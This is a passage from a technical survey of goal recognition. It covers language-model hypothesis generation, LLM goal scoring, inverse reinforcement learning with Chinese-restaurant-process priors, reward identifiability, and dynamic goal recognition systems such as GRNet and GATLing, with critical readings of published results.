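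The reported timing does not fit the reported accuracy either. In the open condition with questions, the last wrong guess came on average 6–7% of the way through a run, so at least 93% of guesses should have been right, but the reported figure is 75–79%. The two measures may use different definitions of a correct guess.

The number of mistakes is more reliable because counting unnecessary steps doesn't require matching free text to a recipe. Every method tested both with and without the list made fewer mistakes with it, and BALI made far fewer than the other systems in the open condition. But the 967 runs covered only 30 fairly ordinary dishes. A language model is likely to generate a goal like making a fruit smoothie, so the experiment gives little idea of how well BALI would infer an unusual one.

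The version with stored plans benefited from knowing the goals in advance. It used a classifier trained on 300,000 action sequences, 10,000 for each recipe, and made no mistakes when questions were allowed.

Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with a real robot arm, mock ingredients and members of their research group who had not worked on the project. One participant asked for something healthy and fetched vegetables. The robot asked whether to use the pan or the bowl, and the participant answered "The bowl", which suggested a salad. The robot then made one mistake, pouring oil into the bowl. Each time step took 12–14 seconds to compute.

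### Free-text hypotheses about beliefs and goals

Two systems from 2025 use language models to infer beliefs as well as goals. Someone who keeps opening empty cupboards may seem to have no sensible goal until the observer considers what that person believes is inside.

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called *thought tracing*, which splits a story into what happened, what the person did and what the person could perceive. A language model then writes four hypotheses about the person's thoughts and updates them at each step. After each action, the model rates how likely the action would be under each hypothesis, choosing from six options that range from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". If a few hypotheses have most of the weight, the algorithm resamples them as a particle filter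 would.

Unlike Open-Ended SIPS, thought tracing does not correct for how likely the model is to propose each hypothesis. A common goal can therefore gain weight simply because the model proposes it more often. Correcting for this would require probabilities that most commercial models do not provide.

Thought tracing improved all four models' answers to questions about people's beliefs on a household benchmark. On questions about goals, it was much less successful:

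| Model | Alone | Thought tracing | Step-by-step reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.8% | 37.8% | 56.1% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.9% | 27.6% | 44.9% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.6% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.7% | 29.6% | 32.7% | 40.8% |

Without step-by-step reasoning, thought tracing lowered every model's score on goal questions. With step-by-step reasoning, it raised two models' scores and lowered two. The 56.1% for GPT-4o is doubtful because the paper lists the model's overall average on that test as 56.0%, which is lower than its scores on both kinds of question.

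*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the structure of a Bayesian model. A language model proposes a few values for each hidden variable, such as a belief or a goal, and estimates the probabilities that link them to each other and to the person's actions. The program combines these probabilities using Bayes' rule. If the result is too uncertain, it adds another hidden variable or considers an earlier action. Each extra variable carries a small penalty, which keeps the explanation from growing without limit.

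AutoToM, which uses GPT-4o, averaged 80.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. On the household benchmark, the scores were 75.5% and 44.0%. These results are good evidence for combining a language model's estimates by explicit calculation, but weaker evidence about proposing unlisted goals, because benchmark questions can supply the answers to choose from. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a florist believes her roses are fresh or damaged. AutoToM also stops once its confidence is high enough, which can happen even when every hypothesis it is considering is wrong.

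### Scoring a fixed list

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tests how well language models score goals they are given, without having to generate them. Each prompt contained a domain model, a starting state, a list of goals and some or all of the actor's actions. The true goal was always on the list, and the language model had to give the goals scores that added up to one. The study used four planning domains, including Blocks World and a harder one in which robots move containers at a dock. There were 429 problems at each level where only some actions were visible and 163 where all were visible. Each problem had about 14 goals on average.

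An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for the highest score. The table therefore also gives the average number of goals each recogniser returned.

| Recogniser | Correct, 10% of actions visible | Correct, 50% visible | Correct, all visible | Goals returned, 10% visible | Goals returned, all visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
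| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

GPT-OSS improved steadily and almost matched landmark counting when all the actions were visible. It appeared to lead when few actions were visible, partly because it returned almost five goals at a time. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's newest model when the study ran, improved only in the later stages. Qwen often returned no answer.

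The study concludes from GPT-4o's nearly unchanged accuracy that the model stayed anchored to its prior expectations. This is slightly too harsh, because GPT-4o returned fewer than half as many goals at the end as at the start without becoming less accurate, which means it must have made some use of the evidence. The conclusion is fair for the dock domain, however. With every action visible, GPT-4o returned an average of 1.9 out of 7.3 goals there and included the right one 25% of the time, about the same as picking 1.9 goals at random.

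The difference between the models may come more from reasoning than from knowledge of the domains. The prompt required scores before the explanation, so a model that answered straight away could not work through the actions first. GPT-OSS probably did much of its reasoning before giving any scores, since it generated about 7,000–11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 generated roughly 900–1,200. Output length alone does not explain the difference, though, because Qwen generated even more tokens.

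All the models were overconfident when few actions were visible, and their explanations often did not match their scores. GPT-4o once wrote that no goal on the list mentioned a certain block, when several did. The models also gave less attention to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first one. The study suggests four remedies but did not test them: putting the reasoning before the scores, tracking the state after every action, training for better calibration, and trying different orders of goals.

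Other work suggests ways to get better scores. Kim and colleagues found that having the model choose from six verbal options was more accurate and stable than using its internal probabilities. Ma and colleagues got much better results from comparing pairs than from prompting for probabilities. Neither result shows that goals scored at 80% are correct 80% of the time. To check that, an observer would need to compare the scores with the actor's known goal over many runs.

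### Unsupported goals and duplicate wordings

A language model can propose a goal that suits the setting but has little to do with the actor's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes proposed irrelevant hypotheses, especially when the question left unclear what counted as a belief or a goal. AutoToM removes hypotheses that its language model rates as unlikely. Without this filter, accuracy was similar but the system used 53% more tokens, so the filter mainly reduced computation. A more independent check would be to translate each goal into facts and use a planner to test whether the actor's earlier moves made sense for it. This works only if the domain model has the necessary facts.

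Free text also lets one goal appear under several names. Suppose a list contains salad and four wordings of tomato pasta, and the probability of the evidence is 0.3 given salad and 0.2 given each wording of pasta. If all five entries have equal priors, salad ranks first at 27%, while each wording of pasta gets 18%, for a total of 73%. This total is inflated because the duplicates give pasta four times the prior probability of salad. Merging them before scoring, with equal priors for the two goals, would give salad 60% and pasta 40%.

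Duplicate candidates can also make a robot ask pointless questions. Four equally likely wordings of the same dish have an entropy of 2 bits, so under BALI's rule the robot would count as completely uncertain even though all four candidates are the same dish.

The 2024 version of GOOD counted any rewording of the right answer as correct in its test, which was easy because the researchers knew where each rewording came from. Thought tracing paraphrases its hypotheses when they become too similar. This varies the wording but may leave four versions of the same idea. It would be better to merge goals that the same final state would satisfy. For goals that cannot be translated into facts, a language model could judge whether two phrases mean the same thing, although it might merge dishes that the person considers different.

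### Marking free-text answers

A recogniser's choice from a list of 30 goals is easy to check, but it is harder to tell whether a generated description such as "a light pasta dinner" matches what someone wanted. Researchers often use another language model to judge this. In the 2024 experiments with GOOD, the judge sometimes made up a rating when the shopping cart or list of actions was empty. Ma and colleagues checked these cases by hand and changed the ratings to zero.

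For the later version, they compared a language-model judge with human raters. The correlation was 0.99 for a sample of shopping results and 0.85 for a sample of household tasks, where 1 means the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly. This supports using the judge to rank methods, but the correlation could be high even if the judge were consistently too generous.

The scoring method can also determine the result in advance. One of the later scores measured whether a reader could trace each action back to a stated goal and penalised systems that did not show their goals. GOOD scored much higher than the systems without a goal list, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this was "expected by design".

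## Learning unlisted goals from unlabelled behaviour

A language model can propose a goal because people have written about similar ones, and an observer can also infer a goal from the actor's own past behaviour. If an actor on the grid walks to (0,9) every morning, the observer can learn that the actor keeps going there even if C was never on the list. The recordings don't have to be labelled with the actor's goals, but the observer has to decide which recordings belong together and what they have in common.

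### Storing plans as they occur

The simplest approach is to let the plan library grow. Kerkez and Cox (2001), in *Incremental Case-Based Plan Recognition Using State Indices*, start with an incomplete library and build it up automatically from observed plans. Each stored plan, or *case*, records the actor's actions and the states it passed through, and the recogniser retrieves cases by state. When the actor reaches a familiar state, the recogniser predicts that the actor will continue as it did before.

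Suppose the library contains one walk from (0,0) straight north to C. The next day the actor starts at (4,6) and walks west, which no stored plan includes. A recogniser that compared only actions would find no match. One that looks up states finds no match until the actor reaches (0,6), then predicts three moves north. It could guess earlier from the most similar stored state, but a nearby cell may be on the other side of a wall.

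Fagan and Cunningham (2003), in *Case-Based Plan Recognition in Computer Games*, used libraries of past games to predict what Space Invaders players would do next. A library of the player's own games seemed to give the best predictions, but a library of someone else's games also worked well. Space Invaders gives players few ways to differ, so this result may not hold in a kitchen or an office.

Later systems match cases less strictly. In *Case-Based Plan Recognition Using Action Sequence Graphs*, Vattam, Aha and Floyd store plans as graphs, and their recogniser tolerated errors in about 20–30% of its input. In *Discovering Underlying Plans Based on Distributed Representations of Actions*, Tian, Zhuo and Kambhampati describe a system that learns from past plans which actions tend to occur together, so it can put together a plan that nobody stored.

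All of these methods learn what actors do but not why, which is often enough to predict the next step. The stored walk to C ends at (0,9), but the actor's aim could have been to reach that cell, to be beside the western edge, or to get nine cells from where it started. A recogniser that has only this walk also can't predict what the actor would do from (9,9), because the walk never goes near that cell.

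### Inferring a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what the actor wants instead of storing its route. It represents the actor's preferences as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state or move, and searches for one that would make the observed behaviour sensible. In an example from Arora and Doshi (2021), an observer could use recorded trajectories of cars joining a motorway to learn how a typical driver weighs safety against speed as she approaches the merge.

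The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward function, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given the reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning has to infer the reward function from given behaviour.

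Many algorithms guess a reward function, compute how an actor with that reward would behave, compare the result with the observations, adjust the guess, and repeat. The goals in earlier sections are a special case in which one state has a positive reward and all others have none. A reward function can also describe preferences that no single end state captures, such as walking to C while avoiding wet grass.

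A single reward function fits the recordings poorly when the actor has several goals. If the actor goes to A on some days and to C on others, the function might give both places a high reward, but that would not explain why the actor walks past one to reach the other. The observer would do better to sort the recordings by goal, though it does not know in advance how many goals there are.

### The Chinese restaurant process

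A *nonparametric* Bayesian model lets the number of groups grow with the data. A common choice of prior is the *Chinese restaurant process*, named after an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables. Each customer either joins a table, with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one. For customer i, the probabilities are

P(join a table with c people) = c / (i − 1 + η)

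P(start a new table) = η / (i − 1 + η)

The *concentration* η controls how readily new tables appear. In goal recognition, the customers can be *traces* (recorded stretches of behaviour), and each table is a group of traces with the same goal.

After nine traces with η = 1, the chance that the tenth starts a new group is 1 / (9 + 1), or 10%. If six of the nine are in group A and three are in group B, the tenth has a 60% chance of joining A and a 30% chance of joining B. With η = 5, the chance of a new group would be 36%. The number of groups grows slowly. With η = 1, the expected number is about three after 10 traces, five after 100 and seven or eight after 1,000.

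These are the probabilities before the observer looks at the tenth trace. The observer then multiplies each by the likelihood of the trace. Suppose the trace is the familiar six moves north and a new group's goal is equally likely to be any cell other than A, B and the start. With the Ramírez–Geffner likelihoods and β = 1, the calculation is:

| Group | Prior probability | Likelihood of six moves north | Posterior probability |
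|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 60% | 0.0025 | 6% |
| Goal B | 30% | 0.00005 | 0.05% |
| A new goal | 10% | 0.24 | 94% |

The new group works like the catch-all hypothesis, and its likelihood is an average over goals the actor might have. Unlike a bare catch-all, it then becomes a separate group that later traces can join.

At first, the observer knows little about the new goal, because the six moves fit C no better than the three cells just south of it. If another trace in the same group starts at (9,9) and goes six cells west, the two traces together point to the north-west corner, and C's probability rises from about 4% to about 12%, the highest of any cell. A few more traces from other directions, or one in which the actor stops at C, would be enough to identify the goal.

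The prior makes rare goals harder to discover as the history gets longer. After 999 traces, two thirds of them to A and one third to B, the prior probability of a new group is one in a thousand. The same six moves north would then give the new goal a probability of about 12%, and the recogniser would attribute them to A. By the ninth move, the new goal's probability would be back at 94%. An observer who expects the actor to keep finding new goals could use a larger η, but would then get more spurious groups.

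### Michini and How's experiments

Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to single moves instead of whole traces. Each group of moves has a *subgoal*, a state with a positive reward, and all other states have a reward of zero. An actor with subgoal g chooses action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, g) = e^(αQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(αQ(s, a′))

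where Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the actor can expect if it takes action a and acts optimally afterwards. The constant α has the same role as β in earlier formulas.

Trying every possible grouping would take far too long, so the algorithm uses *Gibbs sampling*, which changes one unknown at a time:

1. It takes every state the actor visited as a possible subgoal and computes the best behaviour for each.
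2. It puts all the moves in one group with a random subgoal.
3. It draws a new subgoal for each group, favouring subgoals that explain the group's moves well.
4. It reassigns each move to an existing group or a new one, using the restaurant rule and the probability of the move.
5. It repeats the last two steps many times. The combination of groups and subgoals that comes up most often is its answer.

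Michini and How tested the algorithm on a 20×20 grid with walls. The simulated actor could move in eight directions or stay put, and each move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. In the most informative experiment, the actor started at (10,1), went to (19,9), (10,17) and (2,9) in turn, and returned to (10,1). The algorithm received five of these loops, with no labels marking where the actor switched goals.

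The experiment compared two versions of the new algorithm with three established methods that look for a single reward function. Each method was scored by the number of observed moves that differed from the learned reward's predictions, averaged over 25 runs. The three established methods never settled on a good solution, since no simple reward makes an actor leave a place and then go to great trouble to return to it. Both versions of the new algorithm settled on a good solution, and their most frequent answer contained all four subgoals.

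This test favoured the new algorithm, because the actor actually pursued one subgoal after another. In a different experiment, a single reward function generated the behaviour, as the established methods assume, and the new algorithm did as well as they did. The table gives the reported computing times, with totals calculated from the approximate number of iterations each method needed.

| Method | Preparation | Each iteration | Iterations needed | Total |
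|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michini and How | 15.3 s | 0.21 s | 20 | 20 s |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.41 s | 1.16 s | 20 | 24 s |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 0.42 s | 1.65 s | 20 | 33 s |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 0.56 s | 3.27 s | 100 | 328 s |

The experiments measured errors on the same moves that the algorithms had learned from, so they do not show how well the subgoals would predict new behaviour. The actor in these experiments was a program that always made the best choice.

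The most serious limitation for open-set recognition is that Michini and How allow only states the actor has visited as subgoals. This saves a lot of computation and works if the actor eventually reaches each of its goals. But if the observer has only seen the actor walk from (0,0) to (0,6), the algorithm cannot infer C. Allowing every cell as a subgoal would remove this restriction but would require computing the best behaviour for all 400 cells of their grid.

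The algorithm also ignores the order of the moves. It can find the four stops on the loop without learning that (10,17) comes after (19,9), though an observer could get the order from the recordings. A subgoal may also be only a place on the way to something else. If every route to C goes through a doorway, the doorway may well get its own group.

Later methods extend the approach to continuous movement and learn constraints that apply only during part of a task, such as keeping a tool aligned with a surface. Others also model which skills tend to follow one another, so that a skill learned in one task can recur in the next. The groups are still unnamed, so the observer may learn that the actor has a fourth destination and where it is, but someone else has to identify it as the post room.

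### Teammates with unknown rewards

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, describe STUN, a system that controls some members of a team in a video game while unfamiliar programs control the others. STUN must infer its partners' rewards from how they play in order to help them.

The partners' reward is a combination of known components with unknown weights. In the StarCraft experiments, one component was the health of the surviving team members and the other was the damage done to the enemy, so the weights described how cautious or aggressive a partner was. STUN prepares by training many stand-in partners with randomly chosen weights and recording how they play. It also trains its own players to cooperate with each kind of partner. When it meets a real partner, it estimates how likely action a in situation o would be under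 reward R:

P(o, a | R) ∝ Σ K((o, a), (o_j, a_j)) · K_R(R, R_j) / Σ K_R(R, R_l)

The sums run over the recorded examples. K is large when two situation-action pairs are similar, and K_R is large when two rewards are similar. In effect, STUN checks what partners with similar rewards did in similar situations. If the new partner retreats where only cautious stand-ins retreated, the estimate moves towards caution. STUN does no planning or training at this stage, so it is fast enough to use during play.

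On one StarCraft map, STUN earned an average reward of 2.31 with 11 kinds of partner. Players with a fixed aggressive style averaged 2.07. Five other systems had trained with varied partners but did not infer rewards, and the best of them averaged 1.80. STUN had the highest score with nine of the 11 partners. In a simpler predator–prey game, partners changed their behaviour every 20 rounds of training, and STUN adapted within five to ten rounds.

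Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true reward with unlimited data, provided the prior gives some probability to rewards close to it. They then treat the estimate as unbiased, which this result doesn't guarantee after a short period of observation. The condition on the prior matters more here, because STUN can only infer mixtures of caution and aggression. It can infer a mixture it has never encountered, but not the reward of a partner who wants to protect one particular soldier. For that partner, it would return the closest mixture, as a recogniser with a short list returns the closest goal.

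### Learning a missing feature

A reward function can use only the features in the observer's model. Persiani and Hellström make a similar point in *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents in a Theory of Mind*, that an observer can build models of unfamiliar actors only from concepts it already has. For example, a system that manages a building might have one model in which people seek places and another in which they seek other people. It could then recognise that someone walking down a hallway is looking for a friend, but it would need a third model to recognise that someone is avoiding a camera.

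In Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, a robot arm fills such gaps by asking a person for help. In one example, the robot carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and the person pushes the arm away. The robot has no feature for distance from the laptop, so it cannot make sense of the push. It then does the following:

1. It estimates β from the push, as in the earlier work on detecting missing hypotheses. If β is low, it stops and asks for help.
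2. The person gives several *feature traces*. For each one, they place the arm where the missing feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and guide it away until they are comfortable with the distance.
3. A neural network learns a function φ that is close to 1 where the traces start and close to 0 where they end.
4. The robot adds φ to its features with a weight of zero, and then uses the original push to adjust the weight.
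5. It plans a new path.

The network learns from comparisons between states. If φ(s) should be higher than φ(s′), the model gives that ordering a probability of

P(s above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

so an occasional wobble in the person's movement does little harm. Every pair of states along a trace provides one comparison, and a trace of 39 states, the average length, provides 741. Ten such traces give 7,410, plus 90 comparisons that tell the network to treat all the starting points alike and all the end points alike. A full demonstration of the task is less informative about the feature, because the person is also steering towards the destination and weighing other concerns.

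An expert taught the robot six features, including distance from the table, keeping the cup upright and keeping away from a person. With ten traces, the network learned most of them well, even at positions far from any trace. It did worst on a feature that discouraged passing between two objects. The network found misleading patterns when it had both positions and orientations, so the researchers had to choose which to give it, which meant already knowing roughly what kind of feature was missing.

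They then compared their method with inverse reinforcement learning from full demonstrations. In three tasks, the robot knew two features, one of them irrelevant, and had to learn a third. The reward it learned from feature traces was closer to the true reward regardless of the amount of data, and the resulting movements were significantly better.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds also taught three of the features in a simulator. Their features were much better than untrained ones and not significantly different from the expert's, although a study this small could easily miss a difference. The rewards learned with their features were still better than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights, and the researchers told participants which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people might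 not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

The follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also covers a robot that has not yet started working. The person first teaches it one feature at a time, then demonstrates the whole task, so the demonstrations only need to show how the features combine.

This approach suits an assistant whose user wants to be understood. An actor avoiding a camera will not help the observer learn the feature "visible to the camera". Someone else, such as a guard, could demonstrate it by walking from the middle of the camera's view to places outside it. But the observer would first have to suspect that the camera was affecting the actor's behaviour.

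### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Behaviour does not determine the reward, even if the observer has the right features and the actor is perfectly rational. This problem remains when the observer knows exactly how the actor plans, whereas the Armstrong–Mindermann argument depends on the observer not knowing this.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. When rewards depend only on the state, the chosen action π(s) must lead to next states that are on average at least as valuable as those any other action a would lead to:

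Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the discounted reward the actor can expect from s′ onwards by following π. Oh derives this condition in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the reward is zero everywhere, both sides are zero and the condition always holds. The zero reward therefore fits any behaviour, since an actor that wants nothing has no reason to act differently.

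Excluding such empty rewards still leaves many others. *Potential shaping*, a well-known way to produce them, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Φ can assign any number to each state, but must be zero where the process ends. Along a path, each state's number is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so it cancels out.

For example, suppose a corridor has three cells, the start, a middle cell and C, where the walk ends, and γ is 0.9. One actor gets a reward of 1 for reaching C and no other rewards. Another gets 0.45 for stepping from the start to the middle and 0.5 for going on to C, but loses 0.5 for stepping back and 0.05 for each turn it waits in the middle. The direct walk is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to the first actor and 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 to the second. If they step back to the start once before going on to C, the walk is worth about 0.73 to both. The two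 actors will always behave alike, although the second appears to like the middle cell for its own sake.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward different kinds of data leave. They assume unlimited data and an observer who knows the environment and how the actor makes its choices. In the table, a *fragment* is any finite stretch of behaviour.

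| What the observer has | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The best actions of a perfectly rational actor in every state | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions best |
| The behaviour of an actor that makes costly mistakes exponentially less often, with known β | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among the chance outcomes of an action |
| Error-free comparisons between fragments | At least the scale of the reward, and rewards for impossible moves |
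| Comparisons between fragments with occasional errors of a known kind | Only rewards for impossible moves |

A person's mistakes can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. Someone who always picks the better option will choose a reward of 10 over 9 as reliably as over 0. But someone who errs in the way the formula assumes, with β = 1, will choose 10 over 9 only 73% of the time and will almost never choose 0 over 10. The error rate shows the strength of the preference only if errors follow the formula, and Skalse and colleagues note that people rarely fit such models exactly.

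Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the learned reward. To predict a perfectly rational actor in the same environment, the observer can use any reward that has the same best actions as the true one. That reward may predict badly if the environment changes. Suppose that pushing a door opens it in all the recordings. They contain no evidence of how the actor values a push that leaves the door shut, so if the door later starts to stick, the learned reward for a failed push could be anything.

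Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, it can be given any expected value by some reward that still fits all the old behaviour. The result requires rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action. Michini and How's subgoals reward only being in a particular state, so they allow much less of this ambiguity. But they assume that the actor cares only about being in that state, which would be wrong for an actor that also minds getting stuck.

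### What new situations and questions can settle

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data always reduces the ambiguity if the two leave different things undetermined. Most sources from a single environment leave similar gaps, so the researchers recommend using data from several environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how to resolve the ambiguity for actors whose choices include a known degree of randomness. Their method also benefits from behaviour in more than one task.

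An *intervention*, in which the observer changes the environment on purpose, can be especially useful. If every route to C passes through a doorway, the observer could open a second route of the same length. An actor that only wants C will use either one. If it keeps going through the doorway, it may have another goal there, or it may just be following a habit. Moving its starting point would help to tell which.

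Some interventions reveal nothing. In the corridor, the observer might wall off C to see whether the actor still goes to the middle cell. The second actor would gain 0.45 by stepping there but lose 0.05 on every turn it stayed. After discounting, those losses also total 0.45, so it has no more reason to go than the first actor. Potential shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every layout, as long as the discount rate and the places where the process ends stay the same.

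Letting the walk end at the middle cell would distinguish the two actors, because the second could then keep its 0.45. The observer could also distinguish them without changing the environment by asking, "Would you rather walk to the middle and stop there, or not set out at all?" The first actor would have no preference, while the second would prefer to walk. An assistant that can take people only as far as the middle cell would need to know which kind of actor it is helping.

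Asking questions also has limits. The theoretical results assume unlimited comparisons, but a real person will answer only a few and may answer carelessly or dishonestly. The observer also has to think of the right question. Asking whether the actor prefers A or C will not reveal that it is avoiding a camera, however often the question is repeated. An observer who has to stay unnoticed cannot ask questions or rearrange the corridor, and has to wait until a blocked path or a broken camera changes what the actor does.

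## Adding new goals to a working recogniser

After working out what an unlisted goal is, the observer still has to add it to the recogniser's list. This is easy with a planning-based recogniser, because its planner can already plan for any goal that the domain model can express, so the observer only has to write the goal down. In the grid example, adding C to the list means entering (0,9). Ramírez and Geffner's method then makes two extra planner runs whenever it scores the goals.

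A recogniser that learns a separate policy for each goal must train a new policy for each goal added. In *ODGR* (2024), Shamir, Taylor and colleagues found that GRAQL, which learns by trial and error, took 485 seconds on average to learn a single goal on an empty 8×8 grid. Shamir and Mirsky's *GRAML* (2025) reports that DRACO, a related system that uses neural networks and can handle continuous movement, needed ten hours to learn five goals in a simulated car park. Elhadad and colleagues acknowledge that GRAIL's training time also grows in proportion to the number of goals.

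Training can also fail. In *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, Elhadad and Mirsky (2025) trained a policy for one goal in a four-room maze, where the only reward came from reaching the goal. One run succeeded after 200,000–300,000 updates, but another that differed only in its random seed had not succeeded after 2 million.

The planner saves this time at the start, but later it has to run again for each goal and often for each new observation. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise. Its recogniser computes a few near-optimal paths to each goal in advance, stores them as branches of a tree, and compares the actor's path with the branches. A new goal needs some new paths but no training. To keep the tree small, the recogniser merges branches that are almost the same. If it merges too readily, the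 tree can end up with fewer branches than goals, so a new goal close to an old one might not get its own branch.

### Online dynamic goal recognition

In *dynamic goal recognition*, the candidate set changes over time. Shamir, Taylor and colleagues define a version they call Online Dynamic Goal Recognition, in which the recogniser receives its inputs in this order:

T, (G¹, O¹), (G², O²), …, (Gⁿ, Oⁿ)

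The domain T consists of the possible states and actions. Each Gⁱ is a set of goals that replaces the previous set, although the two may overlap. Each Oⁱ contains one or more observed paths, and for every path the recogniser must return the goal in Gⁱ that explains it best. If n is 1, the set of goals never changes and the problem is ordinary goal recognition.

Their example is a visitor with a free day in Massachusetts. At first the observer wants to know which town the visitor is heading for. Once the visitor is in Amherst, the candidate goals are the town's attractions, and inside the natural history museum they are the exhibits. The visitor moves around the same way throughout, so an observer would rather not start again each time the candidates change.

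The definition separates three periods of computation:

- **Domain learning time** runs from when the recogniser receives the domain to when it is ready for a set of goals.
- **Goal adaptation time** runs from when it receives a set of goals to when it is ready for observations.
- **Inference time** runs from when it receives an observed path to when it returns a goal.

Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser does nearly all its computation during inference, while GRAQL does most of its computation during goal adaptation. The systems described below are designed to move this computation into domain learning, before anyone has specified the goals.

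In all of these problems, someone gives the new goals to the observer. Shamir and Mirsky's example is a kitchen robot that infers which recipe a person is following. When someone adds a recipe to the book, the robot has to adapt, but it learns about the recipe from the book, not from watching the cook. If the cook improvises a dish that isn't in the book, the robot will return the closest recipe. Adaptation therefore solves a different problem from detecting an unlisted goal or discovering what it is.

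The experiments also assume that each set of goals arrives before the observations. An observer who discovers a goal halfway through the actor's path would need to add it and rescore the earlier moves. All of the systems below could do this if the observer has recorded the path, but they would have much less time to adapt.

### Scoring facts instead of goals

Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, avoid goal adaptation altogether. Their system, GRNet, trains one neural network for a whole domain. The network reads the names of the observed actions and gives every fact in the domain a score between 0 and 1, depending on how likely that fact is to belong to the actor's goal. The score of a goal is the sum of the scores of its facts:

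score(G) = Σ o_f

Here o_f is the network's score for fact f, and the sum runs over the facts in G. In one example from the paper, an actor picks up block C, stacks it on B and picks up F. The first candidate goal is C on B and F on C, and the second is G on H and H on F. If the network gives the first pair of facts 1.000 and 0.017, and the second pair 0.000 and 0.003, the first goal has the higher total, 1.017 against 0.003. To add another goal, the observer only has to list its facts, because the network has already scored them.

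The researchers trained GRNet on 55,000 examples per domain, which they made by running a planner on random problems and hiding some of the actions. They compared it with Pereira and colleagues' landmark-based recogniser in six domains. With 30% of the actions visible, GRNet chose the right goal in 53–77% of problems, depending on the domain, and the landmark-based recogniser in 39–69%. GRNet was also more accurate in every domain with 50% and 70% visible. It took 0.06 seconds per problem on average, compared with 1.16 seconds for the landmark-based recogniser. But GRNet needs a lot of training data. In a domain about satellites, training on a fifth of the examples gave an accuracy below 40% even when most of the actions were visible.

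Adding up the scores causes a problem when goals differ in size, because no score is negative and so an extra fact can never lower a goal's total. If the list contained both "C on B" and "C on B and F on C", the larger goal would win by 1.017 to 1.000, even though the network gives the extra fact a score of only 0.017. An observer who adds goals of different sizes could instead calculate the probability that each goal is the *whole* goal, as in the earlier example with two packages. Treating the scores as independent probabilities, this favours the smaller goal by 0.983 to 0.017.

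GRNet can handle any combination of facts it was trained on, but not new facts. In the blocks domain, Chiari and colleagues allow up to 22 blocks, which gives 506 facts. If B, A and D were among those blocks, the observer could add BAD to a list of words immediately, but a 23rd block would require a new network.

### Combining what the recogniser learned for other goals

GATLing, the system that Shamir, Taylor and colleagues propose, starts with a few *base goals* chosen to cover the domain. For each one, it learns a value Q(s, a), the reward an actor can expect from taking action a in state s while pursuing that goal. On their 8×8 grid, the base goals were the corners (1,6), (6,6) and (6,1).

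For a new goal, the observer supplies only its position. GATLing then combines the base goals' values into values for the new goal:

Q_new(s, a) = Σ e^(w_i) Q_i(s, a) / Σ e^(w_i)

The weight w_i is the cosine of the angle between the direction from s to the new goal and the direction from s to base goal i. It is 1 if the two directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite.

If the new goal is (4,4), the corner (6,6) lies in the same direction from (3,3), so it contributes 53% of the combined value and the other two corners contribute 24% each. From (5,5), the actor would have to turn back to reach (4,4), so (6,6) contributes only 10% and the other two corners contribute 45% each. The researchers also tried fixed weights based on the distances between goals, but these worked much worse because in some cells they favoured moves away from the new goal.

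GATLing then scores the goals the same way GRAQL does. With a tenth of the path visible, its F₁ score on the empty grid was 0.95 with two goals, 0.90 with three and 0.80 with four. GRAQL, which had trained directly on the new goals, scored 1.00 with two or three goals and 0.90 with four. Both scored 1.00 once half the path was visible. GATLing took 1.56 seconds to add a goal, and GRAQL took about 310 times as long.

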